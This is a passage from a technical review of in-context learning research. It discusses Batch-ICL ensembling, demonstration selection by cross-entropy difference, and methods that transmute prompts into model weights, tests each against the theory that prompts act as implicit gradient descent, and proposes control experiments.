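| Task | 7B: ordinary prompt | 7B: Batch-ICL | 13B: ordinary prompt | 13B: Batch-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| RTE | 53.0% | 65.2% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
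| QNLI | 50.7% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.7% |
| AG News | 28.7% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| MRPC | 40.5% | 66.9% | 52.4% | 56.5% |

Many of the ordinary scores are close to chance, which is 25% on AG News and 50% on the other four tasks. The largest gain, on MRPC, may not come from identifying paraphrases better, because about two thirds of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases and a model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%. The method gave no gain on English–French translation, where BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, fell from 66.4 to 65.9 for the smaller model.

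For SST-2, Zhang and colleagues tried every order of two to five demonstrations. Batch-ICL beat between 60% and 90% of the orders, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. It therefore avoids the worst orders, but with four or five demonstrations it did worse than roughly a third of them.

They also repeated the averaging at successive layers, calling each repetition an epoch. With four demonstrations on SST-2, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 58.8% after one epoch to 67.8% after ten. In this experiment, though, they picked the best layer for each query separately, which requires knowing the right answer, so the gain is an upper limit on what a user could expect.

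Ensembling explains the main results without appealing to gradient descent. Averaging several imperfect predictions usually reduces error, whatever produced them. If four errors are independent, their average has half the standard deviation of one of them. Averaging can also cancel the bias towards the label in each one-demonstration prompt. The accuracy at different layers fits this account. The method failed at early layers, improved abruptly and then stayed good up to the late layers, where averaging hidden states comes close to averaging the final scores.

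The decisive control would average the answer probabilities from the same one-demonstration prompts. If this works as well as Batch-ICL, the method's gains do not depend on combining meta-gradients inside the model. Another control would average an ordinary prompt's answers over several demonstration orders, to measure how much of the gain comes from removing order effects. The ordinary-prompt baseline should also make some use of the 300 labelled examples that Batch-ICL needs to choose its layer. Lu and colleagues' earlier method, which searches for a good demonstration order, did better than Batch-ICL on three of the five tasks with the 13B model.

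### Choosing demonstrations by cross-entropy difference

If a demonstration acts like a training example, the best demonstration should be the example that would help the model most in training. Iter, Pryzant and colleagues (2023) turned this into a selection rule in *In-Context Demonstration Selection with Cross Entropy Difference*. They fine-tuned a separate copy of T-Few, a 3-billion-parameter model, on each candidate example, changing only a small set of added parameters. They then measured which copy best predicted the text of the query and used that copy's training example as the single demonstration.

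To see what the rule measures, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the candidate's log-probability and $g_q$ that of the query's. A small training step of size $\alpha$ on the candidate changes the weights by $\alpha g_i$, so

$$\log P(q;\theta+\alpha g_i)-\log P(q;\theta)\approx\alpha\,g_q\cdot g_i .$$

The rule therefore favours examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the query's. The right-hand side is also a literal meta-gradient, taken with respect to the weight on example $i$. But the training takes place in T-Few, so the calculation uses no derivative of the model that later receives the prompt.

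The candidates were 256 examples drawn equally from eight question-answering datasets. The table gives average scores, which combine accuracy with two measures of word overlap.

| Model | Random | Nearest neighbour | Cross-entropy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | 0.338 | 0.339 | 0.371 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.460 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 0.603 | 0.629 | 0.648 |

The nearest-neighbour method picks the example whose embedding is closest to the query's. Iter and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 0.011 for Davinci and 0.007 for Curie, so the advantage over nearest neighbours is clear for Curie but could be partly due to chance for Davinci.

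Similarity between examples is enough to explain the advantage. Cross-entropy difference selected an example from the same kind of task 90% of the time, compared with 78% for nearest neighbours. For a yes-or-no question about the Tour de France, the nearest neighbour was a question about Napoleon's schools, which had a one-word French answer. Cross-entropy difference selected a yes-or-no question about China's population, which showed the right form of answer.

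A simple control is to choose a random example from the same task. Any remaining advantage over this control would have to come from something more specific than the form of the answer. Researchers could test the gradient account itself by computing $g_q\cdot g_i$ in the model that answers the query and checking whether it predicts the benefit of a demonstration better than T-Few's scores do. The success of T-Few's scores with GPT-3 suggests that they mostly measure properties of the texts. The transfer of DETAIL's scores to another model suggested the same about those scores.

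### Writing a prompt into the weights

The exact MLP formula led to a different kind of method, which calculates a prompt's weight change once, stores it and drops the prompt. This is difficult because the exact change differs for every token. Goldwaser and colleagues add that an update computed for one token cannot simply be reused during free generation, because newly generated tokens change the output of attention.

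Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for one change that works approximately for all queries, as *Learning without training* did for a small regression transformer. They run the model on a set of sample queries with and without an instruction. For token $i$, let $a_i$ be the attention output without the instruction and $\delta_i$ the difference the instruction makes. The average of the $\delta_i$ becomes a fixed vector that shifts the block's output. The change to the MLP's first weight matrix $W$ is the least-squares solution

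$$\Delta=\Big(\sum_i W\delta_i a_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

In one dimension, suppose two tokens have $a=1$ and $a=2$, and both need the MLP's input to rise by 1. The exact changes are 1 and 0.5. The least-squares compromise is 0.6, which raises the inputs by 0.6 and 1.2, too little for the first token and too much for the second. The method repeats this calculation layer by layer. For Gemma, it also puts the fixed vector into the MLP's last weight matrix.

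Tests on Gemma 3 1B compared the original model, given the instruction, with the altered model, which was not. The calculation needed only five or ten sample queries for most tasks. The dictionary had 32 invented entries.

| Task | Original model, with instruction | Altered model, without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
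| Translate Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a dictionary entry, same queries | 100% | 91% |
| Look up a dictionary entry, reworded queries | Not reported | 42.7% |

The translation scores measure similarity in meaning rather than exact matches, and the arithmetic figures are the best over ten steps. The translation, arithmetic and capital tasks used new test items, so the weight change kept most of the instruction's effect on new words and numbers, but only about 60% of the accuracy on new countries. Mazzawi and colleagues don't give the unaltered model's score without the instruction, so we don't know what share of the improvement the weight change kept.

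Rewording the questions lowered accuracy much more, and the loss grew with the number of dictionary entries. The altered model still answered every reworded question correctly with one or two entries, but its accuracy fell to 83.3% with four and 53.0% with 16. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to the wording of the sample queries. A model with the dictionary in its prompt can look up an entry for each question, but a fixed matrix has to work for wordings that were not known when it was computed.

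The method also rewrote toxic sentences, reducing the toxicity score from 90.5% to 6.2%. This was slightly below the 6.7% the original model reached with the instruction, but the rewritten sentences were less similar in meaning to the reference answers.

None of these results requires gradient descent inside the model. The procedure only copies the prompt's effect, so it should work about equally well whether the prompt triggers learning, task recognition or a simple lookup. The prompts also contained instructions and facts rather than demonstrations. One could test the hypothesis by writing few-shot prompts into the weights, first with correct and then with wrong labels, and comparing each change with the one that fine-tuning produces. Mishra and colleagues made part of this comparison using attention outputs and found almost no overlap.

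*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) moves further from the original theory. It trains a model to write its prompt into a small set of extra MLP weights before answering. These weights store the model's own hidden state for the next token. The model learns to do this through further training with the extra weights in place, so the result doesn't indicate what ordinary models do.

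*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) has a language model write the weight changes itself. In one experiment, the model received 16 worked solutions and had to edit the weights so that a bare prompt would work without a trigger phrase. The best-matching edit, a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix, shifted the hidden state at the last prompt token in nearly the same direction as the phrase did, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 in every layer it reached. Other runs rewrote the embeddings of two formatting tokens or built a small lookup unit in the final layer. Because quite different edits can replace the same prompt, finding one that works does not show how the prompt itself works.

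*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) compares closed-form weight edits with gradient training on spatial reasoning. The edits aimed to strengthen or remove signals in the activations, but they failed. Gradient training on worked solutions reached high accuracy and carried over to new wording, but only weakly to new combinations of the problems. The trained model also applied the learned procedure to questions where it did not belong. A Llama model given a description of the method and worked examples in its prompt wrote out its reasoning but became no more accurate. If a prompt acted as gradient descent on its examples, one would expect it to provide at least some of the benefit of training, although training with more examples or more steps could also explain the difference.
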